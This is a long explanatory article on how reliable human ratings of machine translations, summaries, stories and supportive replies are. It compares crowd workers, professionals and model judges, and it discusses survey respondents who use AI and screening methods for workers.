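| Official WMT, Chinese to English | 115 crowd workers | 0.86 | 0–100, compared with a human translation |
| Crowd | 276 for German, 70 for Chinese | 1 | 0–6, compared with the source text |
| Professionals | 6 for each language pair | 3 | 0–6, compared with the source text |
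| Professionals marking errors | 6 others for each language pair | 3 | Weighted count of errors |

The official figures are below 1 because WMT's quality checks removed some ratings. On the 0–6 scale, 6 means perfect meaning and grammar, 4 means most of the meaning survives with few grammar mistakes, and 0 means nonsense.

Raters marked errors using a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. They read the translation in the context of its document, highlight each error, and give it a severity and a category such as mistranslation, omission, grammar or punctuation. A major error may mislead or confuse the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but doesn't change the meaning. Raters can also log a neutral remark, which doesn't affect the score. They mark at most five errors per segment, and if a segment is too garbled for them to separate its errors, they mark all of it as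 a "non-translation".

| Type of error | Points |
|---|---|
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Non-translation | 25 |

Suppose a Chinese article reports that a ministry will close two reactors in March, and the English version reads "The ministry will open two reactor in May ." A rater would mark "open" and "May" as major errors, the missing plural as a minor one, and the space before the full stop as a minor punctuation error. The segment's score is

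5 + 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 11.1

A perfect segment scores 0 and the worst possible scores 25. Raters may differ on severity. If a second rater agrees with these marks but a third thinks the wrong month is minor, the third rater's score is 7.1 and the segment's average is about 9.8.

The weights are a convention. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and clear differences between systems. The MQM standard suggests 10. The choice made little difference to the ranking of systems, which was almost the same when only major errors were counted. Error marking mainly adds a reason for every lost point. A rater who dislikes an unusual but correct phrase has to identify an error in it to lower the score.

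### One human translation, four ranks

The four evaluations disagreed sharply about one of the human translations from Chinese, which Freitag and colleagues call Human-B.

| Evaluation, Chinese to English | Human-B's score | Best machine's score | Human-B's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official WMT crowd, standardised score | −0.029 | 0.102 | 9th |
| Crowd, 0–6 | 5.03 | 5.11 | 7th |
| Professionals, 0–6 | 4.29 | 4.03 | 2nd |
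| Professionals, MQM (lower is better) | 3.62 | 5.03 | 2nd |

One human translation came ninth in the official evaluation, which was last place because the other had no official score. This result may reflect the raters' task as well as the use of a crowd. The official raters compared each translation with another English version rather than with the Chinese, so they could mark down a correct translation for using different words.

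The two evaluations on the 0–6 scale are more directly comparable because both groups rated the same segments and saw the source text and the rest of the document. Human-B ranked seventh in the crowd's ratings and second in the professionals', behind only the other human translation.

Each segment got one rating from the crowd and three from the professionals, so the crowd's averages are noisier, but probably not by enough to matter. If individual ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 point, an average over 2,000 segments has a standard error of about 0.02, much smaller than the 0.26 points by which Human-B led the best machine in the professionals' ratings. A greater risk is that lenient crowd workers happened to rate more of some systems' output than others', which would shift those systems' averages.

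The crowd did better on German. Like the professionals, it ranked the two ordinary human translations first and second. But the best human translation led the best machine by only 0.20 points in the crowd's scores, compared with 1.21 in the professionals'. The crowd scored that human translation 0.15 points higher than the professionals did, and the machine 1.16 points higher. The crowd's leniency was therefore a shared error that favoured the machine. Crowds and experts have disagreed in a similar way about machine-written summaries.

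Toral and colleagues mention an earlier project with the same pattern, in which crowd workers in 11 languages gave machine translations higher marks than professionals did and corrected very little when asked to edit them. Someone with no training in translation may miss a small shift in meaning if the sentence reads well.

Freitag and colleagues also concluded that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source word by word. Their evidence is a third German translation, Human-P, for which linguists had reworded an existing translation as freely as they could without changing its meaning. Professionals ranked it third, above every machine, both on the 0–6 scale and with MQM. The crowd ranked it fifth, and the researchers and translators who rated it in the official evaluation ranked it tenth. A preference for literal translation could plausibly explain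 these results, though nobody tested this directly, and the preference doesn't seem to be confined to crowds.

### Metrics that outdid the official raters

WMT also runs a competition for automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations, usually by comparing them with a human translation. Freitag and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare the metrics' rankings of machine systems with the professionals' MQM ranking. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The metrics averaged 0.64 for German and 0.44 for Chinese. Almost all of them matched the professionals better than WMT's official human ratings did. For Chinese, crowd workers had supplied the official ratings, which correlated negatively with the professionals' ratings.

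This result cast doubt on the official ratings, which WMT had used to decide which metrics were good. A metric that agreed with the professionals could have looked poor only because the crowd disagreed with them.

When Freitag and colleagues added the human translations to the systems being ranked, the metrics' average tau fell to 0.12 for German and 0.16 for Chinese. The metrics could put machines in roughly the right order but often failed to rank the human translations higher, even though these were better. The Chinese figure for machines alone rests on only eight systems, and on average it was not statistically significant. A developer could reasonably have used such a metric to choose between two versions of a system, but not to claim that the system translated as well as people.

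### How many ratings a stable ranking needs

Professional raters are expensive, so Freitag and colleagues estimated how few ratings would be enough. They simulated smaller evaluations by resampling their MQM data and compared each resulting ranking with the ranking from all the data. They needed 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English to reach an expected tau of 0.9. With ten systems, a tau of 0.9 means about two of the 45 pairs are in the wrong order.

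By comparison, the official Chinese evaluation had about 1,700 ratings per system. According to MQM's guidelines, having three people mark one segment costs roughly $1, though the real price varies widely. At that rate, 3,720 ratings would cost about $1,240 per system. The estimates assume one rating per segment and three consecutive segments from each document. With a fixed total of 900 ratings, sampling a few segments from many documents gave a more accurate ranking than rating longer stretches of fewer documents.

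These numbers are high partly because professionals differ too. The six people who marked errors in the Chinese test gave average scores ranging from 3.50 to 6.27, a wider gap than the one between Human-B and the best machine. These differences did little harm to the ranking because each rater marked all ten versions of a document, so a strict rater was strict with every system. An evaluation that gave each system to a different professional could easily have produced the wrong order.

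### What WMT changed

WMT stopped using Mechanical Turk in 2023. By 2025 it was using professional annotators, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). That year's competition covered 30 language pairs and 60 systems, and people rated translations in half the pairs.

For most of those pairs, the annotators used error span annotation (ESA), a simpler method than MQM. Raters highlight errors and mark them as major or minor, but don't have to categorize them. They then score the segment from 0 to 100 themselves, whereas MQM calculates a score from the errors. Reading for errors first gives raters something to base the score on, and leaving out the categories saves time.

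For 2026, WMT (2026) announced that it would collect ratings with a "contrastive" version of ESA. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) presents this as a way to evaluate several translations at once. A rater who sees competing versions of the same passage can apply the same standard to each. The organisers seem to have gone ahead, judging by the title of their findings, "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", in the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page. A 2025 study by Song and colleagues supports the change. Professionals who marked errors in two translations side by side agreed more about which was better, and marked errors more consistently, than when they worked on one at a time.

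WMT therefore changed its raters, its scoring method and the way it shows translations within a few years, so comparing its rankings before and after cannot show how much each change helped.

### Professionals who disagree

Professional annotators' ratings were not reliable in every language. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) studied 70 language pairs at Apple in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*. An outside firm recruited professional annotators, used linguists for rare language pairs, and trained them all to use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Two people independently marked each passage. The passages were long, typically around 140 words in English.

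For nearly every language pair, Krippendorff's alpha between the two rounds of scores was below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. The exceptions included Russian to English and Chinese to English. Agreement was lowest for pairs that did not include English. Annotators also rarely agreed that a passage had no errors, since someone can nearly always find a phrase to improve in several paragraphs of good translation.

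Freitag and colleagues' simulations showed that a ranking of systems can still be useful when agreement on single passages is low. Almaghout and colleagues doubt that 0.667 is a realistic target for such detailed and subjective work. But low agreement is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a particular translation is good, or who plans to test a model judge against individual human scores.

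The Apple team gave four models the same job, with instructions adapted from those given to the human raters. To compare each model with people, they replaced one round of human scores with the model's and recalculated alpha. The table shows the number of language pairs in which agreement was then significantly higher or lower than between the two human rounds.

| Model | Better than between people | No significant difference | Worse than between people |
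|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | 38 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25 | 34 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 42 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 | 12 | 55 |

Gemini looks like an adequate replacement for a human annotator here, but 20 of its 25 wins were in language pairs without English, where human annotators barely agreed with each other. Almaghout and colleagues warn against treating such wins as proof that a model can replace human annotators. On ESA scores from WMT's 2025 competition, where people often agreed better, Gemini did significantly better than people in eight of 44 combinations of language pair and subject area, and significantly worse in 20.

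All four models are well behind the best available in late 2026, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in two of them and set it to low in a third, so the totals probably understate what a current model judge could do. The types of error are more informative than the totals. The models were weak on minor errors, which matter more as translations improve and major errors become rare. They were also worse than people at locating errors. In WMT's 2025 competition for automatic evaluators, the best programs scored 9% to 13% for locating errors to the exact character, compared with 47% for human annotators.

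The clearest failure was in Egyptian Arabic. In the 2025 WMT data, about 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. Raters had instructions to give a score of 0 to any translation in the wrong variety. The human annotators did so consistently, with agreement (alpha) above 0.90. The models scoring the translations had the same instructions but gave these translations high scores because they were otherwise accurate. Alpha between models and people was negative, which means they disagreed more than expected by chance.

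In other cases the human ratings were in doubt. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, the two rounds of human scores had almost no agreement or even negative agreement, while Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other. The researchers suspect something went wrong in one round, and suggest using models to flag such cases. A flag is a reason to recheck both rounds, but it doesn't prove that the round closer to the model is right.

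### People correcting a machine's marks

Since people and models miss different things, researchers have tried having people correct errors that a machine has already marked. Almaghout and colleagues describe two studies of this from 2025. Zouhar and colleagues gave annotators machine-marked errors as a starting point for ESA. They ended up with 1.6 marked errors per segment, compared with 0.5 unaided, and agreed with each other more. Skipping segments where the machine found no errors would have cut the annotation budget by 24%.

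Riley and colleagues did something similar with MQM. Annotators who revised a machine's error marks found errors they would otherwise have missed and took up to 12% less time than when starting from scratch.

Three times as many marks is a large gain only if most of the extra marks are real errors. Higher agreement is also weaker evidence than usual, because annotators who start from the same suggestions may be swayed by them, as the crowd workers were in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* Professionals may be less easily swayed, but a fair test needs a separate group of experts to check the final marks without seeing the machine's suggestions.

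Skipping segments that the model marks as error-free carries a further risk, because nobody reads them. A model that treated Modern Standard Arabic as Egyptian would have marked many of those translations as error-free, and the annotators who scored them 0 would never have seen them. A developer can limit this risk by sending a random sample of the skipped segments to professionals, though this reduces the 24% saving.

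## Summaries and stories rated on Mechanical Turk

Mechanical Turk workers often missed differences between summaries or stories that more experienced readers saw. In the best-known collection of rated summaries, the two groups' scores were almost unrelated. Researchers had sent this work to Mechanical Turk for years. It seems easier than rating translations, which takes a good command of two languages, because any fluent reader can tell whether a short piece of fiction or a summary of an English news article makes sense.

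### SummEval's two panels

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected ratings that researchers still use to test automatic scoring methods. They took 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and 16 systems' summaries of each, for a total of 1,600 summaries. Raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- Coherence: the sentences form an organised whole.
- Consistency: the article supports every statement.
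- Fluency: each sentence is well formed.
- Relevance: the summary selects the important content.

Five Mechanical Turk workers and three experts rated every summary. The workers had at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate, lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia, and earned an average of $12 an hour. The experts had all written about automatic summarization, two in academic papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. Both groups had the same instructions and could read the original article.

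In a second round, the experts rechecked scores that differed from a colleague's by more than two points, and could see the others' scores. Fabbri and colleagues recognised that this might pull scores towards the average, so they encouraged the experts to remain critical.

In Fabbri and colleagues' study, crowd workers at first agreed with each other slightly more than experts did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 versus 0.41). The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 in their second round. But the correlation between the crowd's average score for each summary and the experts' average was close to zero.

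They illustrate the difference with three summaries of an article about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover.

| Summary | Consistency: experts | Consistency: crowd | Fluency: experts | Fluency: crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Unclear pronouns and factual errors | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Accurate, but with repeated words such as "camera camera camera" | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

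The experts marked the second summary down for its facts and the third for its writing, while the crowd gave all three middling scores on both. Fabbri and colleagues suspected that workers formed one overall impression of a summary and that this influenced all four scores, which psychologists call a halo effect.

### One judge, two verdicts

The split between SummEval's panels also matters for testing model judges. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had one judge, the open model Qwen2.5-32B, score all 1,600 summaries. The table shows how its scores correlate with each panel's ratings.

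| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowd worker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A developer with only the expert scores would conclude that the judge was fairly good, while one with only the crowd scores would conclude that it was useless.

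To find out what the two panels were responding to, Narayanan calculated how much of the variation in scores depended on which system had written the summary. The measure, eta squared, divides the variation between groups by the total variation:

η² = Σ n_g (x̄_g − x̄)² / Σ (x_i − x̄)²

Here x_i is the score of one summary, x̄ is the average of all scores, x̄_g is the average for group g, and n_g is the number of summaries in that group.

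Suppose systems A and B each summarise the same two articles. Experts give A's summaries 5 and 4, and B's 2 and 1. The system then explains 90% of the variation in scores and the article 10%. If the crowd instead gives both summaries of the first article a 4 and both of the second a 2, the article explains all of the variation. Even if five workers agreed perfectly on those scores, the scores would not help in choosing between A and B.

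SummEval's crowd scores are similar to this example in one respect, which is that the system explains almost nothing.

| Quality | Experts: system | Experts: article | Crowd: system | Crowd: article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 30% | 14% | 0.6% | 13% |
| Consistency | 34% | 5% | 1.0% | 16% |
| Fluency | 24% | 9% | 1.2% | 11% |
| Relevance | 18% | 23% | 1.2% | 15% |

If the scores were random, the system would explain about 0.9% of their variance and the article about 6.2%. The crowd's scores therefore varied somewhat with the article but not detectably with the system. This makes them of no use for SummEval's main purpose, which is to compare systems.

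### Why reliability checks miss the problem

A common check estimates how closely a panel's average scores would match those of a second panel of the same kind and size. If R₁ is the reliability of a single rater, the reliability of an average of k raters is

R_k = k R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) R₁)

For coherence, a single crowd worker's rating has a reliability (R₁) of 0.49, so the average of five workers' ratings has a reliability of 0.83. The average of three experts' ratings has a reliability of 0.79. Both averages are reliable enough by the usual standards.

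Researchers sometimes correct a judge's correlation for noise in the human scores by dividing it by the square root of R_k. This raises the judge's correlation with the experts on coherence from 0.57 to 0.64. Its correlation with the crowd stays at 0.03, because the correction removes only the effect of random error and the crowd's averages contain little of it.

Both calculations compare crowd workers only with other crowd workers, so they test reliability but not validity. Narayanan suggests also calculating eta squared for whatever the developer wants to compare, which requires no new ratings. A high value doesn't prove that the ratings are valid, since raters could be distinguishing systems by length alone, but a value no higher than chance is a clear warning that they may not be.

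Narayanan also tested several possible explanations for the gap between the panels:

- **Random noise.** Crowd workers predicted one another's scores well, so carelessness alone cannot explain the gap.
- **A halo effect.** If workers had scored overall quality four times, their overall scores should have tracked the experts' overall scores. That correlation was only 0.07.
- **Length.** The crowd's scores had almost no relation to the length of the summary.
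- **A weak judge.** Versions of the judge ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.05. The experts themselves predicted the crowd's scores no better than the largest judge did.

AI use by the workers is also an unlikely explanation, because Fabbri and colleagues published their data more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

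### What remains unsettled

The two panels differed in procedure as well as expertise, since only the experts had a second round in which they saw one another's scores. Narayanan therefore does not claim that either panel is right, and warns against treating the result as evidence that crowd workers do poor work. Separating the effect of expertise from that of the second round would require new ratings, because Narayanan examined 13 collections of human ratings and found only SummEval suitable for comparing two panels summary by summary.

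Some outside evidence does favour the experts' ratings of consistency, though. Several of the 16 systems only copied sentences from the article, so they had little opportunity to invent facts. The experts gave these systems at least 4.97 out of 5, but gave 3.27 to a system that rewrote the text and often garbled it. In one summary, it reported that a Sky Sports columnist had come on as a substitute in a football match, when he had only written about the player who did. Raters who could recognise factual errors should score the copying systems differently from this one, but the crowd did not.

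It is also unclear what the crowd workers were agreeing about. Their averages were highly reliable, but the article and the system together explain less than a fifth of the variation. The workers must therefore have agreed mostly about something in the individual summaries that the experts' scores don't reflect. A clerical error that attached the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of the same article could produce the same pattern. Nobody has reported evidence of such an error, but the checks Narayanan describes would not detect one.

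In a second reanalysis, *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) took the median score of each panel and calculated alpha between the medians. They also tested two model judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, against the experts.

| Quality | Crowd and experts | Gemma 3 and experts | Qwen 3.5 and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
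| Consistency | −0.35 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Fluency | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| Relevance | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Alpha falls when two groups use different parts of the scale, so the negative values don't mean that the crowd preferred the summaries the experts disliked. If one rater gave every summary a 5 and another gave every summary a 4, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither rater preferred any summary over another. The experts' median fluency score was 5 for 86% of summaries, while the crowd's most common score on every quality was 4.

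The instructions for rating fluency included looking for capitalization errors. SummEval's summaries are entirely in lower case, yet the experts gave most of them full marks for fluency. Haldar and colleagues suggest that their own judges may have scored fluency low because they penalised the missing capitals. If so, the judges followed the instructions more closely than the experts did, and their low agreement with the experts is weak evidence that they can't recognise fluent writing.

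The judges' internal activations, the numbers each judge computes while processing a text, offer some support for this. Haldar and colleagues trained simple statistical models to predict the experts' scores from these activations. On fluency, the predictions reached an alpha of 0.42 to 0.60 with the experts. Learning how the experts used the scale explains only part of the improvement, because models trained on the judge's reported score alone did less well. The activations seem to contain information about fluency that the judges' scores did not show.

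The two reanalyses differ on the size of the halo effect, probably mostly because they used different measures. Haldar and colleagues found that the crowd's scores on different qualities had an average alpha of 0.45 with one another, compared with 0.05 for the experts, and concluded that the crowd came close to scoring one quality four times. Narayanan used correlations and found a much smaller difference, 0.54 for the crowd and 0.44 for the experts. The experts nearly always gave high marks for fluency and consistency but lower ones for coherence and relevance, which reduces alpha without affecting correlation.

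### Stories rated by workers and teachers

Stories have no source article to check against, so raters depend even more on their own standards. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, compared crowd workers with English teachers. They took 200 writing prompts from Reddit, each with a human-written story, and had GPT-2, an early language model, write stories for the same prompts. They cut all the stories to 150 words or fewer.

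Three workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt, and how much they liked it. For the main comparisons, workers had to live in an English-speaking country and have at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90%. One group rated only GPT-2's stories. Three other groups rated only the human stories, each on a different day. Another group saw the human and GPT-2 stories for each prompt together and rated both.

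Three English teachers rated all 200 human-written stories and, a week later, all 200 GPT-2 stories. Nobody told them that a machine had written the second set.

| Raters and stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, human stories alone (three days) | 3.86–4.00 | 3.92–4.11 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.37–3.73 |
| Workers, GPT-2 stories alone | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
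| Workers seeing both, human stories | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers seeing both, GPT-2 stories | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers, human stories | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers, GPT-2 stories | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

When workers saw only GPT-2 stories or only human-written ones, they gave the two kinds similar scores. If the ratings of human-written stories had been collected only on the second day, GPT-2 would have scored slightly higher than the human writers on grammar. The teachers rated GPT-2 well below the human writers on everything except grammar, which was sound in its stories. GPT-2's stories often strayed from the prompt, and the teachers found relevance the easiest quality to judge in them.

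Workers did much better when they saw both stories together, and the gaps they saw in coherence, relevance and liking were then about two thirds as large as the teachers' gaps. Karpinska and colleagues think that workers who see only incoherent stories become more generous, and that a human story alongside reminds them what a good one looks like. The teachers similarly said in interviews that it took 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard. Most workers rated only one or two stories.

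Individual workers still disagreed widely when they saw both stories, with alphas between −0.04 and 0.20. Much of this disagreement was random, so it partly cancelled out over 600 ratings, and the averages showed a real difference. SummEval's crowd workers agreed much more but could not tell systems apart. A developer who chose between the two sets of ratings by agreement alone would have wrongly chosen SummEval's.

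Many workers could not have read the stories properly. Mechanical Turk recorded how long a worker held each task, but workers could inflate that time by accepting several tasks at once and doing them one after another. Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between consecutive submissions. One worker with a recorded average of 360 seconds took a median of 13 seconds per story, about a quarter of the fastest teacher's time. On average, 42% of ratings came from workers with a median time below 40 seconds.

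Removing workers who worked too fast from the second day's ratings raised the human-written stories' coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33. Stricter entry requirements did little to keep these workers out. Among workers with at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate, 35% of ratings still came from people who worked too fast. Requesters rarely reject work, so nearly everyone has a high approval rate.

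The teachers weren't consistent either. Their alpha was 0.54 on the relevance of GPT-2's stories but no higher than 0.25 on anything else. When two of them met to rescore the ratings on which they had differed most, one disagreed with her own earlier score in about a fifth of cases. After discussion, the two agreed on 80% of the ratings. The teachers had also rated all the human stories first, so the order could explain some of the gap between the human and GPT-2 scores. A second group of teachers, hired through the freelance site Upwork, reproduced the main result, but they also rated the human stories first.

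Cost was a weak reason to use crowd raters here. Ratings for 200 stories cost $144 on Mechanical Turk, $187.50 from the first group of teachers and $262.50 from the Upwork teachers. Karpinska and colleagues recommend using experts where possible. Otherwise, they suggest showing human and machine text together, limiting the number of tasks per worker, and measuring how long workers actually spend on them.

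GPT-2's faults were also much easier to see than those of later models. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) report in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a review of evaluation methods, that Mechanical Turk raters tend to judge the form of a text more than its content. They add that better machine writing had already led some researchers to replace crowds with teachers or raters trained in person. A rater who relies on form will see little difference between a person's story and one by a model that writes fluently and stays on topic.

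### Raters who use AI

Since ChatGPT's release, researchers have also had to ask whether raters are doing the work themselves. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They recorded the workers' keystrokes and trained a program to recognise ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. The program put the probability of AI use above 50% for 21 of the 46 summaries (46%), and at 98% or higher for 15 (33%).

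The keystroke data support the estimate. The program flagged none of the five summaries that workers typed entirely by hand, and it flagged most of those that contained pasted text but little wording from the original abstract. But the sample was small, and Veselovsky and colleagues chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. Clicking a score from 1 to 5 takes less effort, so workers have less reason to use AI for it, though some might still use it to avoid reading a long article.

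Attention checks offer limited protection against AI-generated responses. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains that researchers designed these checks to catch inattentive people, and that language models follow complicated instructions well. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) reported that an AI agent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials.

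Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that passing one survey's checks is much easier than keeping a false account active on a managed platform, which can verify identities and compare behaviour across many studies. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's work rejected their reply. The distinction is still sound, because Westwood's result shows what an agent can do but doesn't measure how many agents are taking part in studies.

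In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this directly by giving the same survey to 211 people in person, several AI agents, and people recruited through seven online services. Of 12 tests for detecting AI, they selected the five that people rarely failed and ordinary commercial agents often failed. The table shows the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five.

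| Source | Respondents | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from that of the people tested in person, but Mechanical Turk's was far higher than any other. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026 and later closed, so its rate matters mainly for judging recent data from the site.

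A failed test doesn't prove that an agent was responding. People online may look up answers or paste text, which nobody did under supervision. People have also long been mistaken for machines. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, who traced apparent bots to people abroad with little English who answered surveys for money. Those people are also a problem for anyone who needs ratings of English text.

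The tests may also miss people who answer for themselves but get some help from a chatbot. This could be common even on Prolific. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) reports a pilot study there in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some no doubt had other reasons, so the figure suggests possible AI use but doesn't measure how common it was.

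Suspect responses can change a study's results. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

### Screening workers in advance

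The main reply to these problems is that good crowd workers exist and that researchers should find them before the main rating task starts. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Needle in a Haystack* with 200 Mechanical Turk workers. All were in the United States and had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.

After training with examples, the workers answered yes-or-no questions about the quality of three summaries, and the researchers compared the workers' answers with their own. An attention check eliminated 62 workers. Only 26 made at most one mistake and went on to an endurance test, which asked them to rate how well each of 40 summaries captured the important content. Twelve workers finished the test. The process cost $514, or about $43 for each worker who qualified.

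These 12 workers agreed with one another more than did three researchers who took the same endurance test. The highest Cohen's kappa was 0.55 for a pair of workers and 0.27 for a pair of researchers. But one of the 12 workers had submitted most tasks in less time than it normally takes to read the article.

The researchers then invited the workers to a new task, in which they compared the content of summaries with that of a reference summary. The eight who completed it reached an alpha of 0.53. Among 276 workers who had not been screened, alpha was 0.08, and removing those who worked too fast or had done fewer than three tasks barely raised it. A statistical model that estimates each worker's competence from the ratings raised alpha to 0.38 but kept only 19% of the workers. Screening people first therefore wasted much less work than discarding their ratings afterwards.

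On a sample of 50 questions, the screened workers' scores had a correlation of 0.03 with experts' scores. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be strong, absent or negative. Scores from GPT-4, a model from 2023, had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' scores on the same sample, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.96.

Zhang, Mille and colleagues conclude that their process finds workers who agree with each other but does not guarantee that those workers are correct. They suggest adding a test of correctness to the endurance stage. That stage only required workers to finish, so the researchers had compared each worker's judgment with their own on at most three summaries.

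## Emotional support and health advice rated by lay people, clinicians and models

Raters judging emotional support have no source text to check a reply against, as they do when judging a summary. If someone writes that they have lost their job, a rater has to decide whether the reply shows understanding, and trained people differ on what that means. Health advice also contains facts that most lay readers can't check. Crowd workers and other lay people have done well on some questions about such texts and badly on others.

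### Twenty-one questions about empathy

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared how experts, crowd workers and models rated the same 200 text conversations, in which one person describes a problem and another person offers support. The researchers drew 50 from each of four collections, each with its own questions and scales.

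| Collection | Conversations | Questions | Scale | Crowd raters per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Chats between Mechanical Turk workers | 3 | 5 points | 2 |
| EPITOME | Posts and replies in Reddit mental health groups | 3 | 3 points | 1, with up to an hour's training |
| Perceived Empathy | Written replies to a stranger's personal story | 9 | 7 points | 2–4 |
| Lend an Ear | Chats about trouble at work | 6 | 5 points | 2–11 |

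Three of the researchers served as the experts. Two are senior communications professors, and the third is a junior scholar who trained with one of them. They specialize in supportive communication and are not clinicians. The three experts and three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) each gave 1,050 ratings. The models performed similarly, and the main results use Gemini's ratings.

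Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, in which a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Across the 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. The crowd's average score was higher than the experts' on 18 of the questions. Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowd workers gave supporters credit for meaning well, while the experts judged only what the supporters wrote.

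Gemini's 0.60 doesn't mean that it was more reliable than an expert. The researchers compared Gemini's scores with the median of three experts' scores, which is steadier than any one expert's score. Its prompt also included three expert-scored examples from each collection, which showed how those experts rate. The crowd's average also had the advantage of being compared with the median, though it often came from only a few ratings.

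The medians hide large differences between questions. The table gives the range of agreement across the three pairs of experts, then how well Gemini and the crowd each agreed with the experts' median score.

| Question, shortened | Between experts | Gemini and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the reply try to explore the person's experiences and feelings? | 0.74–0.84 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
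| Did the supporter ask questions and encourage the person to say more? | 0.62–0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Did the reply offer practical support, such as advice? | 0.69–0.81 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Did the reply express warmth or concern? | 0.35–0.56 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Did the reply communicate an understanding of the person's feelings? | 0.26–0.62 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Would the reply make the person feel cared for? | 0.39–0.60 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
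| Did the supporter dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.35–0.51 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Experts agreed less on judgments that depend on what the supporter meant and how the other person took it, such as whether the supporter dismissed someone's emotions. Neither is visible in the text, whereas a rater who thinks the supporter asked questions can point to them. Gemini judged dismissal almost as badly as the crowd did, and a developer of a support chatbot would particularly want to catch that fault.

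In one conversation, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something everybody has. One crowd worker agreed, but three others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts rated as dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding. No two experts split in this way, but there were only three experts and up to 11 workers, so the crowd had more chances to produce an odd reading.

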